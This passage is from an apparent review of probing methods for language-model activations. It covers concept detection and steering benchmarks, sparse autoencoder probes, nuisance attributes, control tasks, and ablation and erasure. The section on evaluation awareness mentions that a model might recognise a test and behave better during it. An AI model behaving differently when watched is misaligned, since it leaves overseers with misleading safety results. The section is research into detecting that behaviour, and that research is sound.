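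For steering, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. The team chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and reported results on the other half.

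| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

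The top three detectors were statistically indistinguishable. Difference of means did much better on AxBench than in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, perhaps because many of AxBench's concepts are topics or particular words, which are easier to separate than true and false answers.

The sparse autoencoders did badly when the team relied on the features' labels, scoring 0.695. The score rose to 0.917 when the team used the training examples to find the feature with the highest AUROC. So the dictionaries usually contained a decent detector, but the labels were an unreliable way to find it. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labelling, which tends to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas. However, choosing a feature with labelled examples gives up the method's main advantage, since the same examples are enough to fit a slightly better probe.

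A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 without using Gemma's activations. As with Barenholtz's static embeddings, most of the information was already in the vocabulary. The dataset may have made the task easier, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negatives used for training, so a detector could learn to tell the two writers apart. That shortcut would fail on the hard negatives, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote, but they appeared only in the test.

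The activations had a clearer advantage when the concept was rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts, so that only about 1% of the test set contained the concept, and measured F1. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that contain the concept) and recall (the share of texts with the concept that the detector flags). At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for the difference of means, from 0.88 to 0.53 for word counts and from 0.77 to 0.28 for sparse autoencoder features chosen by label. On the original balanced data, flagging every text would have scored 0.67, only 0.10 below the sparse autoencoder features.

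Prompting steered best by a wide margin. A language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the team placed it before the user's request. Fine-tuning on examples of the concept came next. The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but its steering score was less than half as high. Choosing a better detector from the sparse autoencoder slightly reduced the autoencoder's steering score. In a later rerun, two kinds of small trained add-on to Gemma-2-2B steered well but detected concepts poorly. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports steering scores of 0.867 and 0.914 for the add-ons, but AUROCs of only 0.571 and 0.686 when they were used as probes.

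Researchers still disagree about how the methods rank for steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues, from experiments on Gemma-2-9B, that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines after all.

### Sparse autoencoders with scarce or faulty data

When a dataset is large and clean, an ordinary probe is hard to improve on. A dictionary of meaningful features might help more when examples are few or some are mislabelled, because the probe would have fewer irrelevant patterns to choose from. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks that included recognising front-page headlines, basketball players and places in Manhattan.

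The researchers ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and took the last token's activation at layer 20. To build a sparse autoencoder probe, they found the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to those features alone. They compared this probe with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

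Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a researcher who has a set of tools and uses validation data to pick one for each dataset. They compared the test scores of two such researchers, one with sparse autoencoder probes in the set and one without. Reporting the best test score among many variants would have favored whichever method had the most variants.

With plenty of balanced data, the first researcher chose a sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and ended up with slightly worse results on average. The team then made the task harder in four ways:

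| Difficulty | What the team changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful gain from sparse autoencoders |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | no meaningful gain |
| Noisy labels | up to half of the training labels flipped | no meaningful gain over logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | eight test sets with altered text, such as translations | often worse than logistic regression |

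In the first two conditions, the researcher with the larger set of tools chose sparse autoencoder probes for up to 40 datasets, so the new tools were used but didn't improve the results. For noisy labels and distribution shift, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the team compared a single sparse autoencoder probe with logistic regression directly.

One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", performed much worse under distribution shift. It detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 on French translations. When the team translated "living room" into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. The label was accurate for the English texts but did not indicate this limit. Removing features that a language model judged irrelevant improved results on this task somewhat, but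 by far less than the drop from English to French.

An earlier study from Anthropic had found a small advantage for sparse autoencoder probes. It used each feature's highest value over all the tokens in a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. When they copied this on 60 of their datasets, the share on which sparse autoencoders won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probe access to every token as well, with the formula

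score = Σₜ aₜ (v · hₜ), where aₜ = e^(q · hₜ) / Σₛ e^(q · hₛ)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t. The learned direction q determines how much weight each token receives, and v is used to score the concept. When this method was added to the comparison, the sparse autoencoders' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Much of their earlier advantage had come from being able to use the whole text while being compared with a weaker method.

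Readable features did help the team find faults in the data. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a feature that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts usually ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. The team also found this with logistic regression, by checking which tokens in a large text collection scored highest.

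The most favourable result came from CoLA, a standard set of sentences marked as grammatical or not. One feature appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences, and many of its apparent errors were sentences that the dataset had wrongly marked as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On those disputed sentences, the feature matched the vote better than logistic regression did, though the two were about equally accurate overall. A feature learned without labels can't learn their mistakes, which may be its clearest advantage over a supervised probe.

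The results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B. Eight sparse autoencoder designs released between 2023 and 2024 showed no statistically significant improvement over time. Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of sparse autoencoder research in 2025 after negative results on practical tasks, according to an update cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

### Combining layers and allowing curves

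The probes in these comparisons read one layer at a time, and most were linear. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, remove both restrictions. Their method has the following steps:

1. Collect labelled prompts, as few as 64 for a concept, and record the last token's activation at every layer.
2. At each layer, fit a nonlinear predictor f that compares a new activation with the training activations and gives more weight to the closest ones. At first, all directions count equally towards the distance.
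3. Find out which directions matter to the predictor. The gradient ∇f(h) shows how its output changes when the activation h moves slightly. Average the gradients' outer products over the n training examples: M = 1/n × Σ ∇f(h) ∇f(h)ᵀ.
4. Fit the predictor again, using M to give important directions more weight in the distance, and repeat. The main eigenvectors of the final M are the layer's concept vectors.
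5. Project each layer's activation onto its concept vectors, join the results from all layers into one list, and train a final predictor on that list.

The predictor in the middle three steps is a recursive feature machine. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that this machine was designed for classification and that the concept vectors are a by-product.

The BlueDot puzzle shows why the gradients are useful. Its simplified scores are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the middle two belong to texts that mention a country. A nonlinear predictor could learn f(s) = (9 − s²)/8, which is 1 for those texts and 0 for the rest. Its gradients at the four points are 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75. They average zero, but their squares average 0.31, so M still picks out the direction that a linear probe would miss. The final predictor must be nonlinear too, because the country texts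 still lie between the others when projected onto this direction.

Beaglehole and colleagues tested combinations of linear and nonlinear parts on harder concepts. HaluEval and FAVA contain texts with hallucinations (false or invented content), and ToxicChat contains toxic messages from users. Every row of the table except the last gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | HaluEval, accuracy | HaluEval, transfer to general prompts | FAVA, accuracy | ToxicChat, F1 |
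|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, nonlinear throughout | 93.8% | 83.7% | 68.4% | 0.722 |
| All layers, linear throughout | 92.9% | 84.0% | 66.1% | 0.687 |
| Best layer, nonlinear | 91.6% | 82.0% | 63.9% | 0.566 |
| Best layer, linear regression | 92.0% | 78.6% | 62.6% | 0.648 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 65.2% | 65.2% | 66.9% | 0.544 |

Combining layers helped on all four tests. Nonlinearity helped less consistently. On the original HaluEval questions, a plain logistic probe at its best layer reached 92.8%, one point below the full method. The differences on FAVA are within the reported error of about four points. In the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the all-linear combination scored highest on the toxicity test among activation-based methods, at 0.754.

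Beaglehole and colleagues emphasise that the best activation-based method on every hallucination dataset had a nonlinear part. But they picked the winners by test score, and several of the methods they compared had a nonlinear part. Choosing the method on validation data, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, would be a fairer test. The comparison with GPT-4o is also old, and newer, stronger models would probably be better judges.

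### Fears, favourite places and personas

The team later applied its method to 512 simpler concepts and published the results in *Science* in February 2026. The concepts fall into five classes. The next table gives examples from MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. To find the vector for a fear of marriage, the researchers compared prompts that told the model to play someone afraid of marriage with prompts that didn't.

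The results by class come from *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026), a follow-up study of Llama-3.1-8B. It found that steering success depended heavily on which token the activations came from. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's reply, and the original method used activations from the third. The table shows the share of concepts successfully steered with vectors from different tokens.

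| Class | Examples | Third token (original method) | First token | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | marriage, insects, buttons | 10.3% | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| Liked places | Boston, Kuala Lumpur | 20.0% | 76.7% | 77.9% |
| Personas | Ada Lovelace, Neil deGrasse Tyson | 62.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% |
| Experts | medievalist, social influencer | 54.7% | 36.3% | 78.6% |
| Moods | boastful, detachedly amused | 99.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% |
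| Average | | 49.3% | 61.3% | 78.2% |

Moving two tokens back from the original token raised the success rate for fears from 10% to 75%, so the low rate at the original token did not mean that the model lacks a usable direction for most fears. The same move made moods, personas and experts harder to steer, so no fixed position suits every concept. The method in the last column instead uses, at each layer, whichever of the four tokens attends most to the instruction about the concept.

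Davarmanesh and colleagues also changed the labels. Telling a model to play someone afraid of snakes has a large effect if the next question is about its greatest fear, but little if the question is about the colour of the sky, yet ordinary labels give both prompts a 1. The team instead labelled each prompt with the amount of the model's attention that went to the instruction, and successfully steered about 95% of the concepts.

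These percentages measure steering, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the same vectors would detect a fear or a persona in new text. A detector could also separate the training prompts perfectly just by responding to the instruction, which appears only in the positive prompts.

### Separating concepts that occur together

All of these comparisons score one concept at a time, although real texts combine many. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (science, news, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and scientific. The team repeated some sentences in the training data to control how often positive sentiment and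 science occurred together. The two were uncorrelated in the test sentences.

The team trained a probe for each value of each property in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and compared it with the single sparse autoencoder feature that best tracked the same value. The probes identified the concepts much better than the features did, up to a training correlation of 0.9. The probes' scores were steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then declined, as one would expect if a probe for science increasingly relied on positive words. One type of sparse autoencoder, trained on the differences between pairs of activations, was barely affected even by a perfect correlation, but its scores were lower for most of the range. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods whenever researchers know in advance which concepts they want.

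Most sparse autoencoder features responded to only one of the concepts, but each concept was spread over several features. Probes typically needed about ten features to reach their full accuracy. This helps explain why a single feature is a weak detector even when its label is correct.

Mueller and colleagues then steered with the features but not the probes. They set the best feature for one concept to five times its highest training value and used separate probes at the last layer to measure how much every concept had changed. They defined selectivity as the change in the target concept divided by the total change in the values of the other three properties. In Gemma, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.67, depending on the type of sparse autoencoder and the correlation in the training data. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, but they are spread over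 seven to nine other values, so each averages about half the intended effect.

A feature that responds only to positive sentiment may therefore also change the tense or the domain when researchers steer with it. The team steered with two features at once to check whether they interfere with each other. The combined effect almost exactly matched the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98, so the side effects come from the individual features. The side effects also remained when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training data, so a more balanced dataset would not remove them.

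## Does a high score show that a probe measures its concept?

A probe can predict the labels of new texts well without measuring the concept the labels name. It may have learned the task from its training examples, with little help from the model whose activations it reads. Or it may respond to something that usually accompanies the concept. For example, a probe for scientific texts can come to rely on positive words if scientific texts often contain them.

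### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined the concern that a probe may score well because it learns the task itself, rather than because the model represents the concept. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task with meaningless labels. Each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept it in every sentence, so "cat" might always be a preposition and "ran" always an adjective. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

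| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by a tenth of a percentage point on the real task, but it could also memorise random tags almost perfectly, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe guess their part of speech.

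In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) rejected the distinction between finding information and learning the task. They argued that if a probe can predict the labels from the activations, the activations contain the information, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build. They preferred to compare the activations with a representation of the word alone. By that measure, the language model BERT added information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, because few words are ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects instead that the activations may also help a probe learn the random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which penalises probes that need a lot of data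 or many weights.

Researchers can also design random labels to test for a shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would work. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another, so position alone doesn't explain their scores.

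A probe has high selectivity if it scores much higher on the real labels than on random ones. It may still not measure its concept, because random labels break the link with everything that accompanies the concept as well as with the concept itself. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell three types of reasoning apart, and it was right 100% of the time. A test with shuffled labels confirmed that this was far above chance. But the examples of each type came from a different benchmark, so a probe that recognised only the benchmark would also have scored 100%.

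### Two probes with perfect scores

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows the problem with two simple scores. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be 1 if the review praises the food and 0 if it criticises it. Here T is the target and N is a nuisance attribute, a different property that may be correlated with the target. One probe's score is T, and another's is T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. For α = 0.5, the scores are:

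| Service | Food | T | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 1 | 1.5 |
| good | bad | 1 | 1 |
| bad | good | 0 | 0.5 |
| bad | bad | 0 | 0 |

Both probes have an AUROC of 1 because they rank every review with good service above every review with bad service. This holds for any α below 1, since reviews with good service score at least 1 and the others at most α. But rewriting the sentence about the food changes only the score T + 0.5N. If the four kinds of review are equally common, this score averages 1.25 for good service and 0.25 for bad service, so rewriting the food sentence moves it by half of the gap between these averages.

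Psychologists face the same problem with questionnaires. A test has construct validity to the extent that evidence supports interpreting its scores as measures of the intended trait. Even a highly accurate test needs such evidence, including evidence that people who are equal on the intended trait get similar scores even if they differ on a related one.

A trained probe can use a nuisance attribute even when the concept's own features are enough to separate the classes. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for probes trained to find the widest gap between the classes, as logistic regression does when the classes are separable and nothing limits the weights. Suppose each activation has one number for the concept and one for the nuisance. Two examples with the concept are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two without it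 are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The concept number alone separates them perfectly, with the closest examples 1 away from the boundary. Giving both numbers equal weight puts all four examples √2, or about 1.41, away from the boundary, so a probe trained to widen the gap will use both. The two numbers have the same sign in only two of the four examples, but those are the two closest to the original boundary.

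### Changing only the nuisance

Klein measured how much real probes pick up a nuisance along with their target, using activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of four combinations of target and nuisance, Klein fitted 70 kinds of linear probe to the average activation over a text at seven depths, including differences of means and logistic regressions with various penalties. In the main experiment, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training texts. For the biographies of surgeons and nurses, this is close to the rate in the original data, where 85% of surgeons are men and 91% of nurses are women.

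Klein then paired test texts with edited versions meant to change only the nuisance. The restaurant reviews came with human-written edits. For the biographies, a language model swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. For product reviews, it added or removed negations (changing "doesn't work" to "fails", for example) or references to the writer (changing "Would recommend" to "I would recommend"). Two language models then compared each pair of texts without being told which was the original. Klein kept only the edits that both models rated as preserving the target, and used word lists to check the changes to negation and first person.

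The table covers the probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to that of the most accurate probe, with a margin of 0.01. The last two columns show how far the edits moved these probes' scores on average, as a share of the gap between the two classes.

| Target | Nuisance | Best AUROC, Qwen / Gemma | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad service | good or bad food | 0.966 / 0.979 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
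| Surgeon or nurse | gender | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative or positive product review | first person | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative or positive product review | negation | 0.992 / 0.994 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

In the occupation data, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes were equivalent in accuracy to the best one, so there was almost no reason to choose between them on accuracy. But changing only the person's gender shifted the scores of some of these probes by 9% of the gap between surgeons and nurses, and the scores of others by 42%. Replacing neutral words with synonyms had much less effect, with median shifts of 0.01 to 0.06 across the settings.

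Picking the probe with the highest AUROC did not reliably avoid sensitivity to the nuisance. Across the settings, the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38. Checking that a probe reacts to its target didn't help either, because every service probe with near-best accuracy reacted strongly when an edit changed the service, whether or not it also reacted to the food.

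The two product-review settings show that a probe's training data affects which attributes it relies on. In ordinary reviews, negations are twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both. When the training data linked both attributes to the label equally strongly, the probes relied on the first person at least as much as on negation. A probe may therefore rely on an attribute that has no natural connection with the concept.

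Another test used online comments, with toxicity as the target and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. Again the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training texts. The most accurate probes had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.94 on data with the same correlation, but they usually scored harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither group. The judges rejected most of the edits in this setting, but this result doesn't depend on the edits.

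### What better data and selection repair

When the nuisance matched the target in only half of the training texts, the average shift fell to within 0.08 of zero for occupation and for both kinds of product-review edit. For service, it was between 0.02 and 0.28 in Qwen. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. The typical service probe in Qwen had an average shift of 0.07, but individual scores moved by 0.25 of the class gap when the food changed.

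Klein attributes part of this to the model's activations. The directions for good service and good food overlap, with cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83. A difference-of-means probe for service will therefore also respond to food quality, even if the two are uncorrelated in its training data.

A builder without balanced data can still rank finished probes by their AUROC on texts where target and nuisance disagree, such as biographies of female surgeons and male nurses. This requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. In Qwen, choosing probes this way lowered the shift from 0.69 to 0.54 for service and from 0.22 to 0.13 for occupation. Ordinary AUROC fell by an average of at most 0.012 in each of the four settings. Adding probes that first remove the nuisance direction from the activations lowered the shifts further, to 0.34 for service and 0.03 for occupation. A high score on the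 disagreeing texts does not prove that a probe measures its concept, because a probe that measured only the nuisance, with its sign reversed, would get a perfect score on them.

These repairs work only for a nuisance that someone has named and labelled. A probe that ignores gender may still react to the length of a biography or the names of hospitals. The edits are also imperfect. When two other language models checked samples of the accepted edits, one rated 12% of those involving negation as wrong and the other 22%, for example because the edit had changed the strength of the opinion. The experiments cover only linear probes on two medium-sized models.

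### How the prompts' wording affects a probe

Researchers have used probes to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that recognises a test might behave better during it, which would make safety tests less informative. But test questions tend to look different from ordinary requests, so a probe could score well by detecting their format instead of evaluation awareness.

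*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated a prompt's format from its purpose in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests misclassified 94.5% of user requests as tests after a language model had rewritten them in a benchmark format. It also missed every test prompt that looked like conversation. A second probe, trained with both formats in both classes, misclassified 7.2% of the rewritten requests and missed none of the conversational tests. But this probe may have learned to recognise the source of a prompt rather than whether it was a test, because all the real requests, rewritten or not, came from one collection of user chats and the tests came from other datasets.

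Studies also differ on whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that probe scores rose with size across 15 models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no such trend. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 in the smallest model to 0.586 in the largest.

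*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tested how much such results depend on the wording of the prompts used to build the probe. Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of real use, and paired them in all 36 ways. Both descriptions in a pair introduced the same tasks, and each pair's probe was the difference between the average activations under the two. The probe's score was the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 across layers, measured on 400 separate prompts from a public dataset.

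The next table shows the scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5. The rows all use the same test description, a trial monitored by an oversight team, and differ only in the description of real use. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the model's size.

| Description of real use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
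| Production service answering an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used only the first row would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, while using only the last row would lead to the opposite conclusion. Across all 36 framings, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trends did not come only from the choice of test prompts. When Noël split the prompts into halves, each framing gave a similar slope on both halves, and the estimated reliability for the full set was 0.87.

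The concept directions also varied with the framing. Two directions built from the same framing but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different framings had an average cosine of 0.37. Unrelated directions would have a cosine close to zero, so directions from different framings still partly overlap. Noël estimates that 27% of the variation in the directions is common to all framings, while most of the rest is specific to one of the two descriptions.

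Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from consistent differences between models. A much larger part came from models responding differently to different framings. Suppose that model A scores 0.7 and 0.6 under two framings, while model B scores 0.6 and 0.7. Their averages are equal, and testing either framing on more prompts will only confirm a difference that the other framing reverses. Noël expresses this with a formula for how reliably a study can rank models:

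reliability = V_m / (V_m + V_mf/k + V_mi/n + V_r/(kn))

V_m is the variance between models, V_mf and V_mi are the variances from models reacting differently to framings and to sets of test prompts, and V_r is the remaining variance. The study uses k framings and n sets of test prompts. With one framing and one set of test prompts, reliability was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, because V_mf/k would stay the same. Unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. If models differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine framings would be enough for a reliability of 0.8, a common standard.

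Choices that papers often don't report also had a large effect. Noël compared twelve implementations of the same published description. They differed in details such as which layers and tokens to include and how to encode line breaks. When the analysis included these choices, they accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

Another weakness of the test prompts is that a classifier could separate tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.993 just by counting their words. Noël also built directions from one of the published datasets after randomly swapping the labels within each pair, so the directions carried no information about testing. The score takes the best layer, so even these directions reached 70% to 116% of the published values for four Qwen models.

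The main variance figures are uncertain and come from four models with at most 7 billion parameters. Later tests on two other families, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, again produced both positive and negative trends. But reliability with a single framing ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families. The framings are a designed set and may vary more than those researchers would normally write. All the directions were differences of means, so the results may not hold for a probe trained on many framings at once.

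Noël also attributes the disagreement between the two published studies to their framings. That is doubtful, because both built their probes from 203 contrasting examples, apparently the same set. They tested different models and may have processed the activations differently. The trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported held up when Noël corrected for choosing the best layer; its correlation with size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56.

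### Predicting the activations instead

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the usual procedure with an "encoding probe", which predicts the activation from several known properties at once. They fit a ridge regression on all the properties and measure the unexplained variance, 1 − R². They then refit the regression without one group of properties. The increase in unexplained variance measures what that group contributes beyond the others.

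For the restaurant reviews, such a model would be h ≈ c + aT + bN, where a, b and c are vectors. The vector a would show how the activations differ with service among reviews that give the food the same rating. An ordinary probe for service is trained without the food labels, so it can't separate the two in this way. The regression would still need enough reviews that rate service and food differently.

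Shen and colleagues (EMNLP, October 2026) tested the method mainly on BERT and on versions of wav2vec2, a speech model. Ordinary probes on wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and individual speech sounds with 70.3%, each at its best layer and with every class weighted equally. Yet leaving out the speech sounds increased the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker did, so the higher probe accuracy didn't show that the speaker mattered more to the activations. In a version trained to recognise speakers, the last layers represented almost nothing except the speaker, although an ordinary probe could still identify some speech sounds from them.

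The method also helps with the old question about parts of speech, because adding grammatical properties to static word embeddings improved the regression's predictions of BERT's activations. The activations therefore contain grammatical information beyond the identity of each word.

A property's contribution depends partly on how many numbers describe it. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word embeddings from 100 numbers to 25, the embeddings' contribution to one model fell to 57% of its original size. A property can also be important to the model even if it accounts for very little of the variance. Because the encoding probe describes the activations, it can't validate the score of any particular ordinary probe.

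### What a probe report should contain

Several recent papers already publish some of the necessary checks. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a control with broken links between texts and labels, and another that uses only the surface text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests its probes on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were right for 79% of them, compared with about 62% for three classifiers that saw only the text. This is better evidence than a lead on ordinary examples, because the misleading wording makes the shortcut costly. A sound report on a probe would include the following:

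- **The source of the examples.** Every source and format should appear in both classes. If that is impossible, the probe needs a test on sources that were absent from its training data.
- **Scores to compare with.** These should include control labels that preserve the suspected shortcut and a text-only baseline, such as static word embeddings, on the same examples. If the builder picked the best of many layers, the control must be free to pick its best layer too.
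- **Tests with new wording.** *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists three: leaving all examples with a given word out of the training data, paraphrasing the test examples, and swapping in misleading words. Its own probe for moral content had to pass a harder test, in which both texts in a pair contained the same morally loaded verb and only the context differed.
- **Named nuisance attributes.** For each one, the report should give its correlation with the target in the training data and the AUROC on texts where the two disagree. Where possible, it should also show how far the score moves when an edit changes only the nuisance, next to the effect of a harmless edit. Both average and absolute changes are necessary.
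- **Results for several framings.** Anyone comparing models should publish the score for every framing, not just the average, along with the exact prompts, layers, tokens and processing steps.
- **A claim that matches the tests.** A probe that passes all these checks has good evidence that its score follows the concept in the texts tested. Whether the model acts on that direction requires a separate experiment.

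## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can read information that the model never uses. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for whether a text mentions a place and one for whether it is in capitals, and every later layer multiplies the second number by zero. A probe can then detect capitals perfectly, but changing the second number won't change the output. Real models can also carry unused information, because each layer adds to the residual stream and doesn't have to delete what later layers don't need. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread similarly explains that two features can be active on the same prompt but feed into different later features, so that only one affects the output.

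Some of what a probe finds doesn't depend on training. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which didn't correct for the many comparisons it made, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has a similar problem, since probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. For probes, they cite Ravichander and others (2021), who found that models can encode properties of a sentence that their task doesn't require.

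In the same year, Elazar and others proposed amnesic probing, a test that removes a property from the activations and measures how much worse the model then does its task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that how accurately a probe reads a property need not correspond to how important that property is for the task.

### Adding, removing and erasing a concept

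For a direction w of length 1, the two basic interventions are

steering: h′ = h + a w

ablation: h′ = h − (w · h) w

Steering can show that pushing an activation along w is enough to change the output. For example, steering a time neuron changed the decade a model gave for a song. Steering can't show that the model normally relies on w, because a large push may create an activation that no text would produce, and it may also change other concepts. A useful control is a push in a random direction that disturbs the model's other predictions as much as the push along w does.

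Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on w. If nothing changes, the model may still hold the same information along another direction. The six texts about places and objects from the first worked example show how. The direction (1, −1) separated the two groups perfectly. Ablating it moves the places to (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4) and leaves the objects at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The places still tend to have larger numbers, so a new probe would have an AUROC of 0.78. If the difference of means is ablated instead, the first number becomes zero for every text. Both groups are then at (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3), and no probe can tell them apart.

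Concept erasure aims to change a model's activations so that linear probes can no longer read a concept from them. One older method fits a probe, removes its direction, and repeats this on what remains until linear probes stop working. LEACE, which Belrose and others published in 2023, takes a single step that makes the average activations of the two classes equal while changing the activations as little as possible. A linear probe trained on the result can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess.

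An erasure test is convincing only if it removes all of the target concept and little else. A nonlinear probe may still find the concept after erasure, as with the "country" property in the BlueDot puzzle. Erasure can also remove related information. If most of the surgeons in a dataset are men, erasing occupation also erases some information about gender, so a change in behaviour could come from the loss of either.

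### Where detection and steering peak

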